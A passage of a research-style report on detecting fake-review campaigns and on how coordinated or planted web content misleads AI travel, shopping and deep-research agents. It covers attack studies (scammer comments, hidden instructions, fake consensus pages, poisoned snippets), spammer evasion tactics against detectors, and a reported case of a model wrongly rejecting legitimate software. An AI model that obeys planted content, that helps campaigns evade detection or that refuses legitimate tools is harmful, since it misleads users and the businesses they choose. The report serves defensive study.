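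Two of the six indicators fill gaps in GSRank. One measures whether members give the same star ratings, and the other whether they have reviewed anything outside the group's shared products. The accounts of Big John, Cletus and Jake would score 0.95 on both.

Dhawan and colleagues also built versions of step 1 that used only timing or only ratings. The timing version scored better on their measure of group size in all four data sets, which is further evidence that timing is one of the more dependable signals. That measure needs some caution because it favours large groups, and a detector can make a group larger by adding honest reviewers.

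The ranking test is more informative because it uses labels. All four methods ranked the groups that DeFrauder had found, and the table gives the NDCG for the top 50:

| Ranking method | Yelp, New York | Yelp, wider area | Amazon instruments | Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFrauder | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GSRank | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| GSBP | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| GGSpam | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

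GSBP and GGSpam are earlier graph-based methods. DeFrauder scored highest on three of the four collections, but GSRank, then seven years old, scored clearly higher on the wider Yelp data and very poorly on Amazon. A method's score on one site evidently poorly predicted its score on another. The Yelp labels again came from Yelp's filter, while three human judges labelled the other two collections.

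### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) also passes information between neighbours, but it learns from labelled examples what to pass on. Each account and product starts with a list of numbers describing it. In each layer, the network uses learned weights to blend a node's list with its neighbours' lists. After two layers, an account's list reflects the products it reviewed and the other accounts that reviewed them. A final step turns the list into a probability of fraud. FraudSquad, the detector of AI-written spam, works in much the same way, but its nodes are reviews.

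Most of these networks treat the graph as fixed, although sites add new products and reviews every day. The 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues is an attempt to deal with this:

1. Give every node an anomaly score from 0 to 1, based on how varied its neighbours are and how repetitive the pattern of links around it is. A product whose reviewers are all of one type gets a low diversity value.
2. Divide the history into time windows, and keep only the more important nodes in each.
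3. Blend each node with its neighbours. The network gives a neighbour more influence if it has a high anomaly score or a similar position in the whole graph, and it also takes account of the time between them.
4. Flag an account if its final score is at least 0.68, a cut-off chosen on separate validation data.

The researchers used 701,731 Amazon reviews and a collection from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site. In the Xiaohongshu data, the "products" are videos and the "reviewers" are people who liked or commented on them. The overall AUROC was 0.945 for Amazon, with 89.8% accuracy, and 0.928 for Xiaohongshu, with 88.3% accuracy.

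The results by size of product are less flattering:

| Amazon products | Accuracy | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 reviews | 89.8% | 86.4% | 0.945 |
| 50 to 200 reviews | 81.7% | 78.6% | 0.885 |
| Fewer than 50 reviews | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.835 |

The first row is identical to the overall result, as it is for Xiaohongshu, so the headline figures probably describe only products with many reviews. The most relevant result for a new hotel is the one for products with fewer than 50 reviews, where the method missed more than a quarter of the fake accounts.

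In Zhang and colleagues' tables, a plain graph convolutional network, one of the simplest GNNs, had a slightly higher F1 score than their method in all three Amazon groups, although they write that their method scored highest at every size. Their method had the highest AUROC in all three groups, so it ranked accounts better even though its cut-off did not produce the best F1.

The data are also easier to classify than a real site's. Zhang and colleagues removed accounts and products with fewer than three reviews because they thought spammer groups were less likely to have affected them. This filter removes the throwaway accounts a careful campaign would use. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they decided which accounts were fake, so it isn't clear what the network learned to predict.

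More encouragingly, some of what the network learned seems to generalize to new sites. After training on Amazon, it had an AUROC of 0.858 on Yelp without seeing any Yelp labels, and 0.898 after further training on 5% of them. When it was transferred from Amazon to Xiaohongshu, where the language and the activity both differ, it had an AUROC of 0.760 using only the structure of the graph.

### Sellers who were seen buying reviews

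Most of these tests depend on a site's filter or on people's opinions about what looks fake. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found better evidence by watching sellers recruit reviewers. Sellers buy Amazon reviews in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The researchers collected data from these groups by hand, then followed the products' reviews, ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon.

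He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) studied the review graph in *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*. They knew which sellers were buying reviews, so their labels did not depend on Amazon's filter. Products whose sellers bought reviews were highly clustered, with many reviewers in common.

This is probably because sellers in these groups recruit reviewers from the same pool. A phone charger and a garden hose share few natural customers, but their sellers may hire the same reviewers. That overlap remains whatever the reviewers write. Hollenbeck says in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that many text-based detectors work badly because paid reviewers write to get past Amazon's filter.

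He and colleagues report that, even without the labels, a program could accurately identify review buyers just by finding clusters of closely connected products. They also tried this on Amazon's whole home and kitchen department. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the program flagged about 1,500 of 65,000 products, or 2.3%, and the researchers' own model classed a large share of these as likely buyers. This check is weaker than the first because it relies on a model's prediction rather than on seeing sellers buy reviews.

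This is the best evidence so far that graph methods detect fraud and not just the reviews a filter tends to flag. However, the "honest" label is less certain than the fraud label. A seller who recruits in a Facebook group is almost certainly trying to buy reviews, but one who never appears there may be buying them elsewhere. The method also identifies products rather than reviews, and a product with bought reviews will usually have some honest ones too, so someone deciding which reviews to ignore would still have to look at the individual accounts.

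The study dates from 2022, and the market may have changed since. Two of its co-authors returned to the problem in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026). They point out that regulators and other outsiders usually can't get a platform's private data, so they look for ways to monitor campaigns from public traces.

### How campaigns can adapt

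The easiest way for spammers to adapt is to add ordinary reviews. This can help them evade belief propagation, where each link to an innocent-looking neighbour offsets a link to a suspicious one. It may also help them evade a GNN. In the method by Zhang and colleagues, a neighbour with the highest possible anomaly score gets at most 1.65 times the influence of one with a score of zero, other things being equal. If an account that has reviewed only three highly suspicious products then reviews ten innocent ones, the suspicious products' share of the information it receives from its neighbours falls from all of it to about a third. Zhang and colleagues did not test their network against spammers who were trying to evade it.

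FRAUDAR's developers did run such tests. They added 200 fake accounts and 200 target products to a sample of 2,000 Amazon accounts and 2,000 products, and tried four attacks:

- The fake accounts reviewed only the targets.
- They also posted an equal number of reviews of random other products.
- They did the same but favoured popular products.
- The attacker took over existing accounts, which already had a normal history.

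FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 against all four attacks once each target had about eight fake reviews. SpokEn, the older method it was compared with, reached at most 0.9, and only without camouflage and with more than twelve fake reviews per target. Adding honest reviews of the targets made little difference to FRAUDAR. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the sampled products had only about one genuine review each, so the block of fake reviews stood out sharply.

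Hooi and colleagues also proved a limit on how many fake reviews a campaign can post without being caught. FRAUDAR always returns a block with at least half the highest possible score, so if that block scores *g*, no block in the graph can score more than 2*g*. Suppose a campaign uses *m* accounts on *n* products, and at least a share λ of each product's reviews are fake. No product can then have more than *m*/λ reviews, which puts a floor under the weight of each link. It follows that the campaign can post at most

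2*g*(*m* + *n*) × ln(*m*/λ + 5)

reviews before the guarantee applies. The limit holds even if the spammers know exactly how FRAUDAR works, and no amount of camouflage changes it.

Suppose a campaign wants 15 fake reviews for each of 20 hotels, or 300 in all, *g* is 0.5, and half of each hotel's reviews are fake. The plan that needs the fewest accounts is for 15 accounts to review all 20 hotels. The limit for 15 accounts is 124 reviews, far below 300. The campaign would need at least 46 accounts, about three times as many, to get under the limit. The guarantee therefore makes the campaign harder, though not impossible, because convincing accounts take money or effort to create.

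On some real graphs the limit is much tighter. For TripAdvisor, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 accounts working for 100 to 1,000 hotels would have to average less than one fake review per hotel to stay hidden. The limit was loosest on Amazon. It depends mostly on the densest block of normal activity in the graph, because a campaign no denser than that can hide. For the same reason, the block FRAUDAR returns may be a group of real enthusiasts.

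The guarantee does not protect against a campaign for a single hotel. Under the same assumptions, 15 accounts working on one hotel could post up to 57 reviews before the guarantee applied, but they need to post only 15. A hotel with 15 reviewers who have nothing else in common looks the same in the graph whether or not it paid them.

Spreading reviews out over time weakens the methods that rely on timing, but it doesn't affect FRAUDAR, which ignores dates. To keep ColluEagle from linking any of its accounts, a group would have to post six five-star reviews of one hotel more than 47 days apart, which would take about eight months. Alternating five-star and four-star reviews would shorten that to about four months but lower the fakes' average to 4.5 stars. DeFrauder's window is 20 days, so the group could avoid it by spreading six reviews over about three and a half months. An established hotel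 might accept such a delay, but a new one that wants good reviews before its first busy season probably could not.

The hardest campaigns to detect in the graph are those that use real customers. A hotel that quietly offers its own guests a refund for five stars gets reviews from people who stayed there, have ordinary histories and may never review another place in common. No account is reused, so the graph gives belief propagation and dense-block search little evidence. Each review costs the hotel the price of a room, and the hotel can get reviews only as fast as guests arrive. It also has to trust every guest it approaches not to report the offer.

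## What coordinated content does to agents

A hotel that bribes its own guests, or hires 15 accounts for a single job, may leave nothing in the review graph for a detector to find. This matters because experiments since 2025 suggest that a few fake comments can have a large effect on planning agents, especially when the comments agree with one another.

### Scammers who comment in turn

Yao and colleagues varied the number of simulated scammers who tried to talk their travel planner out of its tentative choices. They used one to four scammers, all running on GPT-4o, and counted a trip as defended only if the planner kept both its hotel and its flight. Six of the eight models they tested had these defence rates:

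| Model | 1 scammer | 2 scammers | 3 scammers | 4 scammers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 78% | 49% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 32% | 14% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Grok-3 Beta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-4o planner kept its hotel in 82% of trips when one scammer commented, but in only 9% with two scammers and 1% with four. All eight models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

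The software around the model also matters. Yao and colleagues ran the same attack on an open-source travel planner that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. This planner resisted a single scammer more than 95% of the time, compared with only 20% for the same model in the researchers' own planner. Against four scammers, the open-source planner's overall defence rate was just 8%.

In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked a Berlin hotel near Checkpoint Charlie with a score of 8.8 from 6,000 reviews. Four commenters called the area crowded or noisy and praised the Michelberger, a hotel near the East Side Gallery. The model switched because "everyone consistently mentioned the overwhelming tourist crowds and noise". In a similar case in Prague, it kept its hotel, reasoning that the commenters had raised only vague concerns and that 1,500 reviews averaged 4.4 out of 5. The model could evidently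 weigh a few comments against a much larger number of reviews, but it did not do so reliably.

The planner may not have made a mistake in Berlin, given the information it had. The Michelberger is a real hotel and the complaints were plausible. Yao and colleagues report no comparison in which honest guests made similar comments, so their test cannot distinguish a planner that is too easily misled from one that responds sensibly to feedback. The test would also give a perfect score to a planner that ignored every comment.

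The test, called WandaPlan, also can't be used to find out whether group detection would help. Its comments have no account names, dates or star ratings, so GSRank and FRAUDAR would have no accounts to link. In place of genuine reviews, the planner sees only the hotel's overall score and number of reviews, so a detector that flagged every comment would always be right. WandaPlan is still evidence that coordinated comments can mislead agents.

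### Web pages that agree

Newer models differ widely in how easily web content misleads them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions that called for recommending a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology. The researchers replaced one or three of the top Google results with pages promoting a chosen brand, and counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended that brand. They call the test SearchGEO, after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web content for AI systems to use.

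Over six kinds of attack, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Attack | Pages replaced | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions for the agent | 1 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Hidden text with false claims | 1 | 2% | 18% |
| Search snippet that differs from its page | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Page that poses as an authority | 1 | 14% | 27% |
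| Pages that agree without citing one another | 3 | 25% | 73% |
| Fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37% | 66% |

Instructions almost never worked, while false evidence often did. The first two rows give the clearest comparison because the text was hidden in the same places and only its phrasing differed. This fits the earlier point that a defence against planted commands can miss a false claim that looks ordinary.

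In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied the number of pages. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating the same source two or three times or moving the pages up or down the results made little difference.

Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the diversity of its sources. That is plausible, but the increase doesn't show that agreement itself is persuasive, because the attacker may simply have had more attempts. If each page had a separate 39% chance of convincing the model, two pages would succeed 63% of the time and three 77%. The comparison with repetition is also imperfect, since the repeated page always looked like an institution's, while the distinct pages looked like a mixture of institutional, news and forum pages. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most vulnerable of the 13 models,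 so the effect may be smaller in the others.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided these attacks by flagging the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answering from the remaining results. This is encouraging because it had only the retrieved text to work with. But a side test suggests that the same caution can lead it to reject legitimate software. When the researchers asked which add-on, or "skill", a user should install for an AI agent, Claude wrongly rejected OpenClaw, a real agent program, or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, even without an attack.

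GPT models had the opposite problem. Only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini, but when three fake pages agreed on an invented skill, it recommended the skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 16 of 18. A model that resists fake consensus about one kind of product may therefore accept it about another. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models tend to rely on what they learned in training, which would help less with a recent or obscure product.

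SearchGEO's success rates apply to attackers who have already got their pages into the search results, which may be the hardest part in practice. But the rates leave out attacks that influenced an answer without securing a recommendation. In 15% of the failed attacks that used a chain of citations, the answer still moved towards the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure for failed attacks that used hidden instructions was 2.5%, which roughly indicates how often answers move that much anyway.

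### Praise without facts

The closest test to ordinary opinion spam is ARSBench, which Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) introduce in *ANTIDOTE*. They collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from JD.com and Taobao, another Chinese shopping site. In each of 20 categories, a model ranked about 50 products after reading their reviews. The researchers then added a sentence of praise to some of the last-place product's existing reviews. One such sentence describes the product as the reviewer's best purchase ever, loved by everyone around them. None of the sentences mentions a feature of the product.

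The more reviews the researchers altered, the higher the product ranked, with both GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Chance would not make the rise grow with the amount of praise, although it could explain a small rise, since a product in last place can only move up.

In a stronger version of the attack, the added sentences made invented claims about the product's features. The table shows how many places it gained:

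| Share of reviews altered | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 18 |
| 60% | 28 | 33 |
| 100% | 40 | 44 |

In a list of about 50, a gain of 40 places takes the worst product close to the top ten.

Empty praise is hard to filter out because honest customers write so much of it. Hou and colleagues analysed 10,000 reviews from four categories and found that only about 20% of the text was about a concrete attribute, such as comfort, noise or delivery.

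A group of spammers could not carry out this attack as described, because it requires editing other people's reviews and they can only post their own. The products in ARSBench have 63 reviews on average, so altering 20% of them means altering about 13. If a group posted 13 new reviews instead, they would make up 17% of the total, which is close to 20%. But no group could match the 100% condition on an established product, since even 63 fakes would make up only half of the reviews. The results for heavily altered products are therefore most relevant to new listings, where a group may write nearly all the reviews.

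ARSBench has the same gap as WandaPlan for testing a group detector. To protect reviewers' privacy, the public version will leave out their names and the exact times of their reviews.

### When agreement is evidence

The ARSBench result seems to conflict with SearchGEO, where repetition changed little. A likely explanation is that a sentence of praise at the end of 40 reviews looks like the opinion of 40 customers, while three copies of one institution's page still look like one source.

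Neither experiment tests this explanation directly. Adding praise to 40 reviews also makes the product's reviews more positive overall, and that alone might raise its rank. A better test would compare 40 sentences of praise in one long review with the same sentences spread over 40 reviews. If the number of apparent customers matters, spreading the praise out should raise the product's rank more.

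Some evidence also counts against the explanation. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeating an assertion can put as much pressure on a model as several distinct speakers. Its working hypothesis is that models treat each repetition as further evidence and weigh it by its stated source. For example, an assertion carries more weight when attributed to an expert panel and less when attributed to a "random string". If so, repetition may matter even when it clearly doesn't come from several people, and SearchGEO's copies may have failed for another reason, such as the format of the search results.

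An agent should give some weight to agreement if the sources are independent. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that a hotel is noisy, and that guests are three times as likely to complain about noise at a noisy hotel as at a quiet one. The odds that the hotel is noisy start at 1 to 9, and each independent complaint multiplies them by three. After *k* complaints the odds are 3ᵏ/9. If the later commenters only repeat the first, their complaints add nothing:

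| Complaints | Chance of noise if independent | Chance of noise if all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that independent votes add up on a logarithmic scale, whereas any number of perfectly correlated votes count as one. Paid complaints can count for even less. If a rival would have bought them whether or not the hotel was noisy, they are no evidence, and the estimated chance of noise should stay at 10%. A planner that mistakes four of them for complaints from independent guests will raise it to 90%.

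*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated a method that treated many reports as independent when they all came from a single piece of evidence. The method's probability estimates got rapidly worse as the number of reports grew. The simulation shows how large the errors from this mistake can be, but not how often real models make it.

Using several agents doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed still accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a separate judge with access to the original material reviewed the case. A travel planner with five cooperating agents may therefore be no safer than a planner with one, if all five see the same reviews.

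A model's response to a majority also depends on who seems to be in it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed more to a majority with unverified credentials than to one with none. Spammers who call themselves frequent business travellers might therefore have more influence than anonymous ones.

A seller can claim popularity without fake accounts. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models two closely matched products and added a sentence to the description of one, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. The extra price measures how strongly the sentence influenced the model.

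When prices were equal, six of the sentences and framings that Buecheler and colleagues tested looked about equally strong, since the model chose the product in at least 95% of trials. But the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a pair of $100 headphones. Attack success rates can hide the same kind of difference between two campaigns that both succeed almost every time, because one could still sell a hotel room at a much higher price than the other. The researchers ran their full set of tests on GPT-4o, so the percentages may be different for newer models.

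### One comment on a busy page

Some attacks need no coordination. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict exactly what such an agent will search for, but different searches on a topic often return the same pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Many of these pages are user-generated content, meaning text that the public can post or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved.

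The researchers asked these agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cryptocurrency. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-generated page the agent had retrieved most often. They edited the search engine's snippet for that page, adding about 13 words that recommended something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. They made this edit after the search engine returned the results and before the agent read them, so they never posted anything online.

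They measured exposure (the agent received the altered snippet), citation (it cited the altered page) and mention (its report named the fictitious product or business):

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Citation | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Mention | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Mention, if exposed | 51% | 49% | 38% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the attacker's content in 38–51% of reports. Those figures are from the last row of the table, which covers only runs in which the agent received the altered snippet. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the fictitious name. A citation could also be harmless, because an agent might cite the page for something a genuine user had written.

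Exposure was probably higher than a real attacker could expect. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' search logs, whereas an attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches. They also put the added words directly into the snippet, but a search engine might show a different part of the page.

A second test avoided the snippet problem. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The added text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports mentioned the fictitious name. The end of a thread is a poor position for an attacker because some agents cut long pages short.

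Altering three snippets instead of one raised the overall mention rate moderately, from 31% to 41% for Co-STORM, from 37% to 46% for STORM and from 22% to 33% for OmniThink. Mention rates also varied widely by topic. Among exposed runs, agents mentioned an invented alternative to a roadside assistance company in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

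All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might repeat the planted recommendation less often. Exposure may be slower to fall, because it depends heavily on what the search engine returns. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, which would have meant posting false content on the live web, but they did examine which sources two such agents cited. User-generated content made up 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so their exposure may differ greatly.

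Group detection would be little use against a single comment like this, because there are no other accounts to compare with the one that posted it. A marketing agency that posted such comments for many clients might reuse its accounts, which would make it easier to find.

### Campaigns aimed at AI answers

Companies already post on forums to influence AI answers. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that sellers of peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take as supplements, have been spamming the Reddit forum r/biohackers. TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* quotes the forum's moderators as saying that companies "are using us for AEO (answer engine optimization)", which means writing content that AI systems will repeat.

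These posts can be hard to recognise. According to Shopifreaks' *Brands are spamming Reddit's r/biohackers* (2026), marketing agencies use old accounts with human-looking histories, and sometimes pay real people, to slip brand names into popular discussions. A long history would also keep an account's burst score low.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread in which someone apparently asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from a peptide-tracking app. A moderator believes the app's makers wrote it, but this is unproven, and a real user could have posted the same thing. The article also quotes the argument that AI systems "export their trust" to the moderators of sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Many of these moderators are volunteers, who now have to screen content for AI companies' customers as well as for their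 own readers.

Fake votes can move a comment towards the top of a thread, where an agent that reads only the first part of a page is more likely to see it. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day.

These reports are good evidence that companies are trying to influence AI answers, but they don't show how often the companies succeed. After moderators reported such attempts, Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements. The agent received the planted text in 99 cases and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 of them, or 10% of all questions. The 46% rate among exposed cases was similar to that in the main experiment, but the agent came across the planted text less often because the questions were more varied.

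*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a live test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. An invented concept is probably the easiest case, since no other page contradicts the planted ones. A long-established hotel has hundreds of genuine reviews that an agent might find instead, but a hotel that opened last month may have almost none.

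## Which review signals the platform holds and which reach the agent

The agents in these experiments had little besides text to judge. A real review site has much more evidence, but outsiders can see only part of it. The table shows who can usually see each signal. A crawler here is a program that automatically collects many product pages and reviewer profiles from the same site.

| Signal | Platform | Outside crawler | Agent with a full page | Agent with a short snippet |
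|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes | All public reviews | Reviews on the page | A sentence or two |
| Star rating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often only the average |
| Date | To the second | Day or month | Day or month | Rarely |
| Verified purchase | The order itself | A label, on some sites | A label, on some sites | Rarely |
| Account name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Full account history | Yes | If profiles are public | Only by opening each profile | No |
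| Device and payment data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deleted reviews | Yes | Only if it saved them earlier | No | No |

A booking site records who paid for a room, while a site such as Yelp usually has no record of a reviewer's visit. An agent can see some of the reviews Yelp distrusts if it opens the separate page of filtered reviews.

### Which detectors can run where

| Detector | What it needs | Least access that is enough |
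|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Wording | A snippet, though short texts are harder to judge |
| Burst of reviews, rating deviation | All of one product's ratings, with dates | A full page |
| Reviews per day, self-similarity | One account's history | A full page and the reviewer's profile |
| GSRank, ColluEagle, DeFrauder | Dated reviews of many products, with account names | A crawler |
| FRAUDAR | Who reviewed what across the site | A crawler |
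| JARVIS | Accounts, devices and internet addresses | The platform |

An agent that loads a hotel's page can check for a burst of reviews with simple arithmetic. Suppose the hotel averages two reviews a week and then gets nine in one week. If guests post independently and at a steady rate, the chance of nine or more in a given week is about 1 in 4,200. The chance of at least one such week in two years is about 2.5%, so the burst deserves a closer look.

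A sudden flood of reviews may have nothing to do with a spammer group. In 2025, Yelp placed more than 1,190 Unusual Activity Alerts on the pages of American businesses that had attracted public attention and then a flood of reviews from people who had never been customers. Such reviews can appear without anyone paying for them, but they can mislead an agent as badly as paid ones.

The calculation also requires all the reviews, but a page often shows only some of them. Trustpilot's *Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reports that the site now puts the "most relevant" reviews at the top. If an agent receives ten reviews picked at random from the hotel's 208, it will see on average fewer than one of the nine from the busy week.

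Checking for shared histories takes more work, but doesn't always require crawling the whole site. An agent could open the profile of everyone who reviewed one hotel and look for other businesses they have in common. The British consumer group Which? did roughly this by hand, as Walsh describes in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*. Its investigators invented a company and bought five-star reviews for it from a broker. On Facebook, they linked the 19 profiles that reviewed the company to 168 other businesses. All 19 had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon, and one reviewer had apparently used a mechanic in west London, a bail bondsman in Connecticut and a removal service in Canada.

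All of this was public, but a planner comparing 20 hotels with 40 reviewers each would have to open 800 profiles before recommending one, and a site might well mistake the planner for a hostile crawler. The method also fails when the accounts are new. Which? found a business on Trustpilot where first-time reviewers had left 91% of the five-star ratings, so those reviewers had no histories to compare.

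### What only the platform can see

The platform can see which device and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) each review came from, so it may notice when one person runs 15 single-use accounts from the same phone, even though the review graph doesn't reveal it. In 2025, Yelp placed 363 Suspicious Review Activity Alerts on business pages after finding many suspicious positive reviews from a single IP address, or reviews by people who might belong to a group that trades reviews.

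JARVIS, which Lu and colleagues built to improve on JD.com's existing detector, makes heavy use of such connections:

1. It finds the 25 reviews from the past 30 days that most resemble the suspect review in wording and pictures.
2. It adds the accounts, devices and IP addresses behind those reviews, and other reviews from the same sources at about the same time.
3. A language model examines the resulting network for signs of collusion and writes a verdict with its reasons.
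4. The site acts automatically on high-risk cases and sends medium-risk ones to its staff.

In tests, JARVIS had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 90.1%, 3.5 and 7.1 percentage points higher than the existing detector. Removing the accounts, devices, IP addresses and products from the network worsened the results more than removing the similar reviews. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of private data, because outsiders can often see accounts and products too. Recall may also be lower across the whole site. JD.com receives more than 1.5 million new reviews a day, and JARVIS examines a review only when unusual site figures trigger a check or a staff member requests one.

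Suspicious patterns in device data can also have innocent explanations. Guests who post from a hotel's lobby share its IP address, so an honest hotel with good wifi could look like a source of fake reviews. Guests whom the hotel has bribed will mostly post from their own phones, so even the platform has little evidence to identify them.

### How much platforms remove

Platforms remove fake reviews in very large numbers. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) gives the latest figures for Google Maps. Tripadvisor's latest figures are for 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025), because the company reports only every two years (*IN TRIPADVISOR WE TRUST*, Travel Industry Today).

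| Site | Year | What the site counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | Over 292 million policy-violating reviews blocked or removed, over 1 billion published |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million fake reviews removed |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 2.7 million fraudulent reviews |
| Yelp | 2025 | About 2.4 million reviews removed by staff, 3.7 million not recommended |

These totals can't be used to rank the sites because they cover different things. Google's includes everything that breaks its policies and doesn't separate reviews blocked before publication from those removed afterward. Yelp's includes all reviews from accounts it closed for breaking its rules. Tripadvisor reports that its staff moderated 4.2 million reviews, or 13.5% of the total, which implies about 31 million reviews altogether. By Tripadvisor's own count, about 9% of those 31 million were fraudulent.

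None of the totals can be used to work out how many fakes a site missed. Trustpilot would have removed 7.8 million fakes if it had received 8.7 million and caught 90% of them, leaving about 0.9 million, or if it had received 15.6 million and caught half, leaving 7.8 million. It removed 4.5 million in 2024, 90% of them automatically, according to TechInformed. The 73% increase since then may mean that its detectors improved, that spammers posted more fakes, or both. Trustpilot reports a rise in fake reviews across the industry.

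The totals also don't show how many honest reviews a site removed by mistake. Tripadvisor deleted more than 200,000 reviews in 2024 because it suspected that AI had written them, yet it told CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing and are not fake. Tripadvisor bans them anyway because it doesn't want a "sea of sameness".

How quickly a platform removes fake reviews matters as much as how many it removes. A fake review that stays up for a month can influence every booking an agent makes in that month, and the hotel keeps the money after the review disappears. When Which? reported 29 fake profiles to Facebook, Facebook first removed 18 and took more than a month to remove the rest. The invented company gained 19 reviews on Google within a week. On Trustpilot, it had 19 five-star reviews within three weeks and a score of 4.6, compared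 with an average of 3.6 for its category.

That investigation dates from several years ago, when the UK government was still planning its current law on fake reviews. Samantaray writes that when fake reviews flood a business's page, Google now removes them, pauses new reviews and displays a banner explaining the pause. This should shorten the delay for obvious bursts, but it would do less about a group that posts two reviews a week.

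### Outside checkers

For several years, shoppers could use Fakespot, a free browser tool, to get a grade for how reliable the reviews on an Amazon listing were. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, bought Fakespot in 2023 and closed it in 2025. An agent could have used such a service before buying, as shoppers did.

Fakespot had to work from public pages, so, like an agent, it couldn't check a purchase or an IP address. But an outside checker that crawls a site regularly has two advantages over an agent that visits once. It can compare accounts across many products, as He and colleagues did when they found review buyers on Amazon, and it can save old copies of pages.

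Old copies of the reviews are useful because a missing review may be one the platform rejected. Reviewers took down only 2% of the reviews posted on Yelp in 2025, and Yelp's staff removed far more. If 15 reviews of a restaurant vanish between March and May, Yelp probably removed most of them, so a checker could treat the restaurant's remaining praise with more caution. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many removals have nothing to do with the business. For example, Yelp closed more than 1.3 million accounts in 2025, mainly over fake airline support lines.

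### Summaries and trust labels

Sites increasingly offer summaries in place of reviews. Trustpilot introduced AI-generated ones in 2025. Summaries save an agent time, but they omit account names and dates, so the agent can't do even the burst calculation. If six of a hotel's ten reviews are fake and favourable, the summary will probably be favourable too, and the agent won't know that six of the reviews were nearly identical and posted in the same week.

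Labels could make up for some of this, because they let a platform share a conclusion without revealing the evidence. A "verified" label is supposed to mean that the reviewer was a customer. In March 2026, Italy's competition regulator fined Trustpilot €4 million for failing to check adequately that reviews were authentic, including some it had labelled as verified. The Italian Competition Authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026) adds that businesses could choose which customers Trustpilot invited to review them.

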